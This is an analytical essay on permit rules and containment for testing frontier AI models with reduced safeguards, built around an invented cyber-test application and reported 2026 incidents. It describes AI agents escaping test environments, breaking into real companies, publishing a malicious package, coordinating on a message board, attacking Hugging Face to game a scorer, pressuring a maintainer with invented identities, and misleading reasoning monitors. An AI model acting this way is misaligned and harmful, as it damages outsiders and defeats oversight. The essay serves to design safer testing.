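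Texas offers companies legal protection and limited market access while they test AI systems without the usual state licences or other authorisations. Applicants need approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and any other relevant agency. They must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and submit a plan for reducing the risks. They must also prove that they comply with federal AI laws, which a state cannot waive. Delaware has been drafting a sandbox specifically for AI agents, which would include many products built on frontier models.

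Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would extend the method to federal rules by letting developers ask for waivers, including from the requirement for FDA approval. The bill made no progress in 2025. The AI Growth Lab, which the British government proposed in October 2025, would also relax rules.

In December 2025, the FDA opened a narrower route, a pilot called TEMPO. It lets up to 40 American manufacturers, ten for each medical use covered, offer digital health devices that lack the usual authorisation to patients in a programme run by Medicare's innovation centre. The cap applies to companies, so it does not by itself limit how many patients one faulty device can reach.

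| Scheme | What it relaxes | Who decides | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes, Article 57 | Fines, and under Article 59 some limits on reusing personal data | National authorities; possibly the AI Office | Set in the sandbox plan | National sandboxes due by 2 August 2027 |
| EU real-world tests, Article 60 | The conformity assessment before use | National market surveillance authorities | Six months, plus six | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
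| Utah | State rules covered by the agreement | The AI policy office and the agency concerned | Limited period | Three health care agreements by early 2026 |
| Texas | State licences and other authorisations | Department of Information Resources and any agency concerned | Limited period and market access | Established by state law |
| FDA's TEMPO pilot | Authorisation before marketing | FDA | 40 manufacturers | Announced in December 2025 |
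| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Federal regulations | Federal government | Set by the waiver | No progress in 2025 |

Utah's method is the best model for a test permit because the agency that enforces a rule has to agree to suspend it. That agency is likely to know what the rule prevents, and it will face the complaints if the trial goes wrong. A general innovation office that could waive other agencies' rules without their consent would have less reason to be cautious. But a frontier model can cause harm that no single agency oversees, such as a cyberattack on a company in another state. An agreement between one developer and one regulator also gives the people at risk no say.

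Under their sandbox schemes, Utah and Texas can suspend only their own rules. If Congress passed one of the bills on frontier AI and the law banned the operation of non-compliant models, a developer would need federal permission for a test even if a state had approved it.

### What sandboxes have achieved

Ahern finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and most of the evidence comes from fintech. Ahern cites two studies, by Cornelli and colleagues (2024) and by Goo and Heo (2020), that support a positive correlation between opening a sandbox and venture capital investment in fintech. Ahern suggests that investors welcome the lower regulatory risk.

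That is plausible, but two other things could explain the same pattern. A government may open a sandbox because its fintech industry is already growing, in which case investment would have risen anyway. Regulators also choose which companies get in. If 100 companies apply and the regulator admits the 30 with the best products, those 30 will probably raise more money than the rest even if the sandbox does nothing for them.

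The FCA designed its sandbox to promote competition, and policymakers around the world have reported mixed results on that aim. Ahern credits sandboxes with helping selected companies through complicated rules and getting them to market sooner. But sandboxes take a lot of staff time per company, and lighter services such as advice desks can help many more small firms. An AI office with 20 experts would have to choose between having them work closely with three companies and having them read 100 test plans.

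Neither investment nor market entry measures safety. A company with a dangerous product can raise money and reach customers quickly. If a sandbox trial leads the company to abandon that product, the trial has succeeded, even though the company will count as a failure in both statistics. Ahern says that small-scale testing reduces the risk to consumers. It does limit the total harm a fault can do during the trial, but this doesn't show that products are safer after going through a sandbox.

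No known study directly compares the injuries, losses or complaints of people who used sandbox products with those of people who used similar products from outside the sandbox. Small trials would make this comparison difficult because, like small drug trials, they miss rare harms. A researcher would need to combine many trials, which would be possible only if they all recorded harm in the same way.

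The EU's sandboxes may eventually supply some of this information. Each authority must report every year on its sandbox, including incidents and lessons learned, starting a year after the sandbox opens. It must publish either the report or an abstract. The more detailed exit reports become public only if both the company and the authority agree. A company whose test went badly has little reason to agree afterwards, so a drafter who wants evidence on safety should require companies to accept publication of the incident record before they enter the sandbox.

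## What an application must show, with a worked example

An application for a test permit needs eight parts: the failure, the question, the reason a safer test won't do, the possible harms, the evidence of containment, the limits, the stopping rules and the person responsible. A reviewer should read them in that order, because a test with no clear question isn't worth any risk, however good its containment.

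This section uses an invented example. A law requires every released model to refuse to help break into other people's computers, and allows one failure in 1,000 requests. A developer's software-writing model helps with one such request in ten. The developer has retrained it and wants to compare the old and new versions on 250 attack tasks, running each version 20 times per task, for a total of 10,000 contained runs. The developer will switch off the separate programs that block misuse in its products but keep the refusals that the model learned in training.

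### The failure and the question

The developer should name the rule that the model fails and give a count of the failures. A reviewer can accept "200 failures in 2,000 requests", with the model version and test dates, since a sample of that size puts the true failure rate between about 8.7% and 11.3%. The reviewer should refuse an application that has no measurement or has one taken from a different version.

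A weak answer usually gives vague quantities. Irregular, a company whose test environments let models from three AI developers reach the internet, published an account titled *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It used terms such as "several" and "a handful" and gave no total, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out.

The developer should pose a question that the results can settle, and state what it will do in response to each answer. In this example, the developer asks whether the new version still refuses when it works through an attack over many steps, and on which tasks it still fails. If the new version fails in more than 1% of runs, the developer will abandon this method of retraining. An aim such as "to better understand the model's cyber capabilities" is too weak, because no result would complete it. The reviewer should refuse the application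 if no result would change what the developer does next.

The reviewer should also check whether the question requires as many runs as the developer proposes. If the old version fails in 10% of runs and the new one in 1%, 235 runs of each would produce about 23 failures in the old version and two in the new, which is enough to tell them apart. The developer has to justify the other 9,530 runs as necessary to find out which tasks cause the remaining failures and to show that the new version meets the legal limit.

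### Why a safer test would not do

The safest way to test refusals is to send the model a request and read its answer, without giving it any computer to attack. The developer in the invented case has done this, and the new version refuses nearly everything when asked outright. But this test can't show whether the model would carry out the same attack in 40 innocent-looking steps, which is a good reason for going further.

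A second option is to have another AI model simulate the computers under attack, so that nothing reaches a real machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes using this method on a model the company had deliberately trained to misbehave. The weakness is that the model being tested may notice that the computers are simulated. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic could not tell to what extent its newer models did harm in simulations only because they had correctly concluded that nothing was real.

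A reviewer should therefore accept some runs on real machines, but expect the developer to have tried the simulation first. If the developer has skipped a safer test that would answer the question, the reviewer should refuse. Lack of time alone is a weak justification. Irregular describes running thousands of simulations in a typical 48 to 72 hours. A deadline like that explains why a tester might skip the safer method, but it doesn't show that the method fails.

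### Who could be harmed

The developer should list the people outside the company whom the test could harm, the worst plausible damage to each, and who would pay for it. It can start with past incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a company that happened to share its name with a fictional target. A model took the company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had also deleted records. Another model published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

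Individuals can be targets too. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that invented several identities to pressure the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

Victims may not know that anything has happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in. A good application therefore explains how the developer would find and warn victims, and shows that the developer has the money or insurance to compensate them. The reviewer should refuse the application if the plausible damage exceeds what the developer can pay, or if nobody could undo the damage, as with code that spreads by itself.

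The most common weak answer is likely to be that outsiders face no risk because the test is contained, when the developer still has to prove that it is. Another is an assurance that covers the wrong people. Irregular, for example, wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of a *customer's* systems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the sentence was probably true but could mislead in context, since the victims were third parties.

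### Evidence of containment

A reviewer should ask for dated results of checks on the actual machines, not just a description of the design. In Anthropic's incidents, the model was told that it had no internet access, and both Anthropic and its contractor believed this, but a misconfiguration had left access open. An applicant writing that week would have made the same false statement in good faith.

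Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Results from all three would be good evidence, especially from someone who hadn't built the environment. The reviewer should refuse if the developer has changed the environment since the last check. A contractor's general assurance is weak evidence, and so is a plan that relies on telling the model to stay inside.

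### Limits and stopping rules

Under a cap on the number of runs, a ten-minute run counts the same as a 30-hour run. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular found that trouble usually came late, after hundreds of turns. The permit should therefore also limit the length of each run, the number of copies running at once and the number of staff who can start a run.

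The invented developer proposes four-hour runs, with 50 copies of the model running at a time and 12 named staff. At that pace, the 10,000 runs would take about 33 days, so the reviewer could accept a six-week permit but should refuse a request for a year. The four-hour limit may lead the developer to underestimate what the model could do with more time. A round number with no derivation is a sign of a weak answer, so the developer needs to show that the 10,000 runs come from 250 tasks, two versions and 20 repeats.

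Stopping rules need to exist before the first run, because people can easily misread a warning during a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May a team at the company saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant the earlier activity was. They had the affected service rebuilt, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

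One possible rule is that any unplanned internet access stops every run until someone has explained the access. This rule would have applied in May. The reviewer should accept rules of this kind, with a trigger that a computer can detect, an automatic stop and a stated condition for restarting. A promise to stop "if serious concerns arise" is weak because it leaves the decision to people who want to finish. If the developer will stop only after it finds real damage, the reviewer should refuse.

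### The person responsible

An application to test an AI system should name one qualified person who can stop the test without asking anyone, and a deputy who can do so while that person is asleep. The FDA's rules similarly require a drug trial's protocol to name its investigators.

That person should also be responsible for contractors, since Anthropic traced the open internet access to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. The reviewer should refuse the application if the named person has no power to halt the contractor's machines. Naming a department instead of a person is a weak answer. So is a list of promised improvements with nobody named as responsible for them. Woodward made this criticism of Irregular's account, which had no dates, named owners or criteria that outsiders could check.

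### The chance of an incident in 10,000 runs

The best starting figure for the invented case comes from Anthropic's review, because the models in it ran under similar conditions, without product safeguards but with their safety training. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. If each new run carried the same risk independently, the chance of at least one incident would be

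1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

To keep the chance of an incident below 1%, the permit office could allow only about 470 runs. The limit would have to cover the whole programme of tests. Otherwise, the developer could split its 10,000 runs among 22 applications and bring the risk back to 19%. Even then, an office that granted 100 unrelated permits, each with a 1% chance of an incident, would have a 63% chance of at least one.

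Three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000, so the 19% could be anywhere from 4% to 46%.

What is counted makes a larger difference. One of the three incidents involved four runs, so there were six harmful runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts its first scan had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as severe. AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access, found that agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs.

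| Basis | Count | Rate | Chance of at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review, by incident | 3 in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 | 19% |
| The same review, by harmful run | 6 in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 35% |
| Irregular's upper limit | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 63% |
| Anthropic's wider search, by incident | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million | 0.008% |
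| AISI, with internet access | 10 in 122 | 1 in 12 | Almost 100% |

The wider search, which an applicant would naturally prefer, included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, so its rate is far too low for a test made up entirely of attacks. AISI's rate is too high for a sealed test, and it also includes unsuccessful attempts. The reviewer should insist on a rate from runs like the ones the developer proposes.

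### The rule of three

A developer may answer that its own model has never escaped, in which case the rule of three, used earlier for drug and vehicle trials, gives an upper limit on the model's escape rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce that record only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

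After 10,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 1 in 3,300. The hypothetical developer could finish its test without an incident and still not have shown that its model is as safe as those in Anthropic's review. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 clean runs.

The 1% limit is even harder to meet this way. For 10,000 runs, it requires a rate of about 1 in a million, which would take three million clean runs to demonstrate. A permit office that demanded this would recreate the circular problem, because the developer would need permission for three million runs to justify 10,000.

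The same rule is more useful for the safeguard that the model failed. The law allows one failure in 1,000, so about 3,000 runs without a failure can show that the new version complies. The developer plans 5,000 runs, which is reasonable.

### Why the sum can mislead

The 19% figure is based on the assumption that runs are independent of each other. But all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in misconfigured tests built by the same contractor, and a faulty set-up puts every run that uses it at risk.

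Suppose one test environment in 20 has an open path to the internet, and one run in 1,000 in such an environment ends in a break-in. The average rate is 1 in 20,000, and the formula for independent runs gives a 39% chance of an incident in 10,000 runs. But the developer does all 10,000 runs in a single environment, so they are not independent. There is a 95% chance that the environment is sealed and nothing happens, and a 5% chance that it is open and about ten break-ins follow. The chance of any incident is only 5%, but the damage would be about ten times that of a single break-in.

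In this example, capping the test at 470 runs lowers the chance from 5% to about 1.9%. A check that catches nine faulty environments in ten lowers it to 0.5% and lets the developer do all 10,000 runs. A permit office with limited time should therefore check the set-up before arguing about the number of runs.

Clean records have the same weakness. A developer that has completed 300,000 clean runs in one environment has learned little about the next environment its contractor builds. To estimate the chance that the next one is faulty, the *n* in the rule of three must be the number of environments. After 60 sound environments, the share with faults could still be 5%.

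Runs can also influence each other directly. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries through a software service that many supposedly separate runs could reach. In such cases the risk grows as the test goes on, so a thousand early runs without incident are poor evidence that later runs will be safe.

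Some tasks are also much riskier than others. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An average over all the tasks would hide this difference. A developer could lower the risk considerably by leaving out tasks that may be impossible.

Finally, a new model may behave differently from the models used to estimate the rate. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured hacking test in simulation, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Claude Mythos 5. The rate was 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version, so it doesn't simply rise with each release. Anthropic warned that the absolute figures are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But the rates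 vary so much that a developer shouldn't rely on another model's rate without testing its own model.

Greater capability adds a separate danger, because a test environment that contained last year's model may not contain a more capable one this year. Anthropic's models went through a path that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to make their own path.

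### Three decisions on the invented application

**A grant**
Suppose none of the developer's test machines, including those that run the model, is connected to outside networks. Staff load the necessary software beforehand and wipe each machine between runs. An outside firm checked the finished set-up the day before filing, people have solved all 250 tasks, and the model failed to get out in 500 supervised attempts. The rest of the application is as described above.

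The office should allow all 10,000 runs, mainly because a model that breaks out of its own machine still has no route to anyone else's. The 500 failed escape attempts matter less, since so few can't rule out a rare escape. A cap of 470 runs would add little protection, and with only 235 runs of the new version, the developer couldn't show that it meets the legal limit.

**A conditional grant.** Now suppose a contractor hosts the test on rented cloud computers, only the contractor has checked the isolation, and 50 of the tasks have no known solution. The question is still good, and the developer can fix the plan's faults. The office should require an outside check before the first run and after every change. It should also remove the 50 unsolved tasks, which cuts 2,000 runs. The developer loses some information about the model's upper limits, but it can apply for those tasks separately.

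The developer would then run each version once on each remaining task, for 400 runs, and someone outside the team would read the logs before the other 7,600 began. Even at Anthropic's rate, 400 runs have less than a 1% chance of an incident, so a clean batch would prove little about rare break-ins. But the person reading the logs would look for any unplanned connections, which are probably much more common. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside.

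**A refusal.** In the last version, the developer wants open internet access to make the test realistic. Staff will review the logs once a week, the application lists "the safety team" as the contact, and nobody has tried the simulated test. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. That is a fair argument, and the office shouldn't refuse the application only because it asks for internet access.

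The office should refuse the application because the developer has no way to notice and stop a run that attacks outsiders. At AISI's rate, about 820 of the 10,000 runs would go out of bounds, and a weekly review would find them days too late. The office should give these reasons in writing and list what would change its decision: a named person, live monitoring that ends a run automatically, and results from the simulated test, which the developer can carry out without putting anyone else's computers at risk.

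## Keeping the test contained

In a drug trial, containment means limiting how many people receive a drug before doctors can see what it does. In a road test, it means having something that stops the car when the new software fails. In a field trial of a crop, it means keeping seed and pollen on the plot. Each field has had a failure that changed how people run tests. Rice is a relevant precedent for software because a plant can spread without anyone's help, as can a model that copies itself.

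### Volunteers dosed ten minutes apart

In March 2006, eight healthy men at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that monkeys had tolerated, and staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart. The first severe symptoms appeared after roughly an hour, when nearly all the men had already received their infusions. All six men given the drug went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

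Britain's medicines regulator had approved the trial. Its investigators found no manufacturing or dosing error that explained the reactions, and concluded that the drug had acted on humans in a way the animal tests had not predicted. No reviewer could have been sure of foreseeing this. But if staff had waited a day after dosing the first man before dosing the other five, they would have stopped the trial with one person in hospital instead of six.

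An expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended later that year that staff dose the first people one at a time, waiting long enough between them to observe a reaction. The European Medicines Agency put similar advice into a guideline in 2007. Duff's group also preferred to base the first dose of a risky drug on the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans. The developer of TGN1412 had instead divided the largest dose that did monkeys no harm by a safety factor, which gave a far higher first dose.

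An AI tester can copy the waiting rule almost directly, provided the wait is longer than the harm takes to appear. The long runs in Anthropic's incidents suggest that could take many hours. A tester who starts one copy of a model, watches it for an hour and then starts 50 more has repeated the London timetable, because the first copy has not run long enough for harm to appear.

The dosing rule is also useful for setting permissions. A model's good behaviour in a simulation is a bit like the monkeys' tolerance of TGN1412, since both come from a stand-in that may differ from the real thing in the one respect that matters. It would be safer to start with the fewest permissions that could produce a useful result than with the most that caused no trouble in the simulation.

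### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber was testing its driving software on a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, when the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber had also made its software wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Uber therefore relied on the human operator to intervene, but the operator was watching a television show on a phone.

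The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, reported in 2019 that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

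Uber had a respectable reason for disabling automatic emergency braking, just as AI developers have one for switching off refusals. Its mistake was to remove one protection without strengthening the others. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking in 2018, so Uber needed neither an exemption nor outside approval to disable it.

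The Board can only make recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads and to judge whether the company's plan was adequate. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing the risks. Uber had already put the second operator back and found a way to keep Volvo's automatic braking active during tests, which suggests that it could have tested with the braking active from the beginning.

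### Rice that left the test plots

Between 1998 and 2001, Aventis CropScience ran field trials in the United States of LLRICE601, a rice genetically modified to survive a weedkiller. The company dropped the variety without seeking permission to sell it. In August 2006, the US government announced that traces of it had turned up in the country's commercial long-grain rice.

Containment had meant keeping the test rice a set distance from other rice and controlling what happened to the seed. The US Department of Agriculture investigated for more than a year but could not establish how the rice had escaped, partly because records and seed samples were missing. One commercial variety contaminated with it came from a Louisiana research station that had also taken part in the trials, so the two plausibly mixed there, though this is unproven.

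American regulators saw no danger to health, but the rice still cost the industry money because Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice and the European Union required tests on shipments. In 2011, Bayer, which had bought Aventis CropScience after the trials ended, agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. A study for Greenpeace put the cost to the whole industry as high as about $1.3 billion, but Greenpeace campaigns against genetically modified crops, and the figure includes forecasts of lost trade.

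The department's own Inspector General had warned it about its oversight of field trials in an audit published in December 2005, eight months before the announcement. The auditors found that the department did not always know exactly where its approved trials were, and that for many trials it had never reviewed the written plan for containing the crop. In two cases, large harvests of plants engineered to produce drugs had been stored at the test sites for over a year without the department's knowledge.

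The LLRICE601 trials took place before the audit, so better oversight in 2005 would not have kept the rice on its plots, though it might have prevented later escapes. In 2008, Congress ordered the department to improve record-keeping, sample storage, isolation distances and the clarity of contracts between the parties to a trial. Unclear responsibilities between a developer and its contractor caused trouble again in 2026.

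### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI ran its cyber test on virtual computers with no direct link to the internet. But the computers could connect to an internal company service that fetched software packages from the internet. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get out of the test environment.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents, or separate working copies of a model, that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that its models had used accounts on four other online services during the attack.

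In its August report, OpenAI blamed both the models and its own precautions. The models looked for ways to cheat, rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and adopted goals from one another's messages. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It had tested the isolation beforehand without finding the flaws.

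METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to pass. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce answers, although news reports often described the attack as an attempt to steal them. A permit condition that kept test answers off the internet would therefore not have prevented the attack.

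Models had been exploiting the package service for weeks before the test used it. In May and June, models in training used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One of them was the research prototype that later led the attack.

### One contractor, four developers

Irregular's environments caused a different kind of failure. One test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company access a protected database. Irregular simulated the company and gave the model the company's name and its addresses inside the simulation, but mistakenly left the simulation connected to the internet. In a few runs, models targeted a real domain with the same name.

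Four rival developers had models tested in Irregular's faulty set-ups. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened there, in seven runs. OpenAI also reported an incident there, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of such cases. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

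Meta's case is the least documented. The company confirmed that one of its models got internet access during a test and exploited a weakness in another organisation's service, and it blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and, citing an unnamed source, reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. According to The News, Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

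Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta (Blunt Rochester, 2026) describes all these cases as successful efforts by models to get out of several isolated environments. That fits OpenAI's July case fairly well, but at Irregular the way out was already open. The difference matters to a permit office because a simple check can find an open connection, while even a careful check may miss an unknown flaw.

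The companies' accounts of the cause don't fully agree. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the fault lay in something that several scenarios had in common. Anthropic describes a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, whereas Meta attributes the error to Irregular alone.

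Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's disposition to behave as intended. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and Anthropic thought they had believed it. It later reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and found that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the signs of a real target were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Another model, which had stopped by itself during the original incident, continued in most of the reruns.

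The revised account is more convincing because it is based on experiments, while the first relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It also makes containment more important. If a false statement in the instructions had been the only cause, better instructions would have been enough, but a model that explains away evidence needs a barrier that does not depend on the model's judgement.

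The UK's AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so there was no barrier that could fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said the attempts failed and that it knew of no resulting harm.

### Five conditions for a permit

These failures suggest five conditions. The table estimates whether each one would have prevented the failure or greatly reduced the damage.

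| Failure | Outside inspection before the first run | Small first stage | No shared infrastructure | Live monitoring | One party answerable for contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 | Unlikely | Yes, for everyone after the first volunteer | Not relevant | No; staff were already watching | No |
| Tempe | Probably | No | Not relevant | Only with an automatic stop | No |
| LLRICE601 | Partly | No; the trials were already small | Possibly | Earlier discovery | Better records |
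| OpenAI's July tests | Partly | Possibly | Probably | Probably | No; OpenAI ran the tests |
| Irregular's tests | Yes | Unlikely | No | Probably | Probably |
| AISI's tests | No; the access was deliberate | Partly | No | Partly | No |

### Inspection before the first run

The inspector should come from outside both the developer and the contractor, and should examine the actual machines. As the crop audit shows, an office that approves plans without knowing where the trials are can't tell whether anyone follows the plans.

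The main job is to list every connection that leaves the test machines and find out where each one leads. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to allow only the connection to the model by default. An inspector with such a list would have found Irregular's open internet connection in an afternoon.

OpenAI's case is harder because an inspector would probably have missed the flaw, as OpenAI's own testers did. But the connection to the package service was known, and so was the service's access to the internet. Even without knowing of any flaw in the service, an inspector could have asked OpenAI to load the packages beforehand and disconnect it.

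The inspector should also check that the names of fictional targets don't match real domains. Irregular did a background check on its invented company and missed the real domain, and people register new domains every day. One easy remedy is to use names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But such names might make it easier for a model to realise that it is in a test and behave differently, so a developer may have good reason to want realistic ones. In that case, someone needs to repeat the check before every batch.

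Finally, the inspector should read the instructions the model will receive. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first still applies if the isolation fails. This seems to help with some models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns that hinted it had no authorisation. But given the Mythos 5 results, a permit office shouldn't rely on such wording to contain a test.

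Inspection would not have saved the TGN1412 volunteers, whose trial had passed official review. It finds faults that someone knows how to look for.

### Small first stages

A first stage limits the damage from a fault that appears quickly and often. The developer might run five copies to completion, have someone read the logs, and only then start 50. The first stage has to keep both the number of copies and what each copy can reach small. One of Anthropic's runs scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets before it broke into a company's systems, so a limit of one run would have done very little to protect those targets.

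Developers will usually not see rare faults in the first stage. Even at Irregular's upper limit of one incident in 10,000 runs, a first stage of 50 runs has a 0.5% chance of containing one, and a developer would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rice trials were also small, but a few stray seeds still caused contamination.

Some problems also arise only in large stages. OpenAI's agents became dangerous partly because there were so many of them, with some looking for weaknesses while others coordinated the work. Five copies might have left only a few notes that no other copy answered. The permit should therefore treat each large increase in the number of copies as a new stage with its own review, even if nothing else about the test has changed.

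### No shared infrastructure

No run should be able to write to anything that another run can read. The test should also share no services with training or the developer's ordinary work. If OpenAI had given every run its own read-only set of packages, its agents would have had no message board, and a model that broke through one barrier would have done so alone. The same principle would have kept experimental rice away from a station that grew seed for farmers.

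This condition slows testing and makes the results somewhat less accurate. A run may fail because the model needs a package that nobody loaded, which is unrelated to the model's ability. Staff can add the package and repeat the run. In a test of 10,000 runs, this might happen hundreds of times, which is annoying but mostly adds computing costs.

Some developers will want to keep a shared service for convenience. OpenAI's remedy, a compromise between that and disconnection, was to build controls meant to ensure that breaking into one service does not by itself give a model internet access. That is a reasonable minimum for ordinary tests. If a model has found previously unknown flaws in such services, a permit office should require disconnection, since two barriers of the same kind may well have similar flaws.

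Separating the test machines from the developer's own systems protects the developer better than it protects outsiders. Anthropic ran its tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This worked as intended, but the models attacked other companies instead.

### Live monitoring

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, praised Anthropic for reviewing its records but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic later said it had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

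Both companies have since tested their monitors on the recorded incidents. OpenAI concluded that the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch the behaviour reliably. These results are encouraging, but an incident is easier to detect when the monitor's designers already know what it looked like.

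Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. One type that Anthropic tested missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Cyber tests also trigger many false alarms, since existing tools flag most of the attacks that the model is supposed to carry out, as Irregular points out.

A sealed test allows a much simpler monitor. If the permit lists every address the test machines may contact, a program can end the run at the first attempt to contact any other, whatever the model writes. The program has to run on a machine the model can't reach. This would have worked at Irregular, but at OpenAI the program would also have needed to watch the package service's connections, because the models' own machines were contacting only an address they were allowed to use.

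That rule cannot apply to tests that deliberately include internet access, so these tests need a monitor to assess whether each action is within the agreed scope. The monitor will sometimes be wrong, which is a good reason to permit such tests rarely and keep them small.

An automatic stop should come first, with a person deciding whether to restart, because having someone watch a screen is not enough. Uber's operator had one task, but the car nearly always drove itself without trouble, and the operator stopped paying attention. Someone who watches thousands of runs without a problem will do the same.

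Monitoring also doesn't replace removed protections that would have stopped the harm directly. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Some of that protection would interfere with a test of maximum ability, but perhaps not all of it. As with Volvo's brakes, the developer should have to show that each protection it removes would interfere with the test.

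### One party answerable for contractors

Eriksen, quoted by Nolan, also asked who is responsible for the damage when an agent goes out of bounds. The permit for a contractor's test should name the responsible party in advance, and the simplest choice is the developer. It decides to run the model without safeguards, it usually has more money than the contractor, and it can refuse to hand over the model until it is satisfied with the set-up. Anthropic has accepted something close to this, saying it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

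The rule would have addressed the misunderstanding over internet access, because a developer that must sign for the configuration has a strong reason to ask for it in writing. Blunt Rochester asked Meta who at the company is authorized to approve a test with reduced cyber refusals. A permit could name that person and require them to sign the contractor's list of open connections as well.

Bayer's settlement covered damage from trials that another company had run before Bayer bought it. This is a useful precedent for AI permits, which should also bind whoever later owns the developer, since damage can be discovered years after a test.

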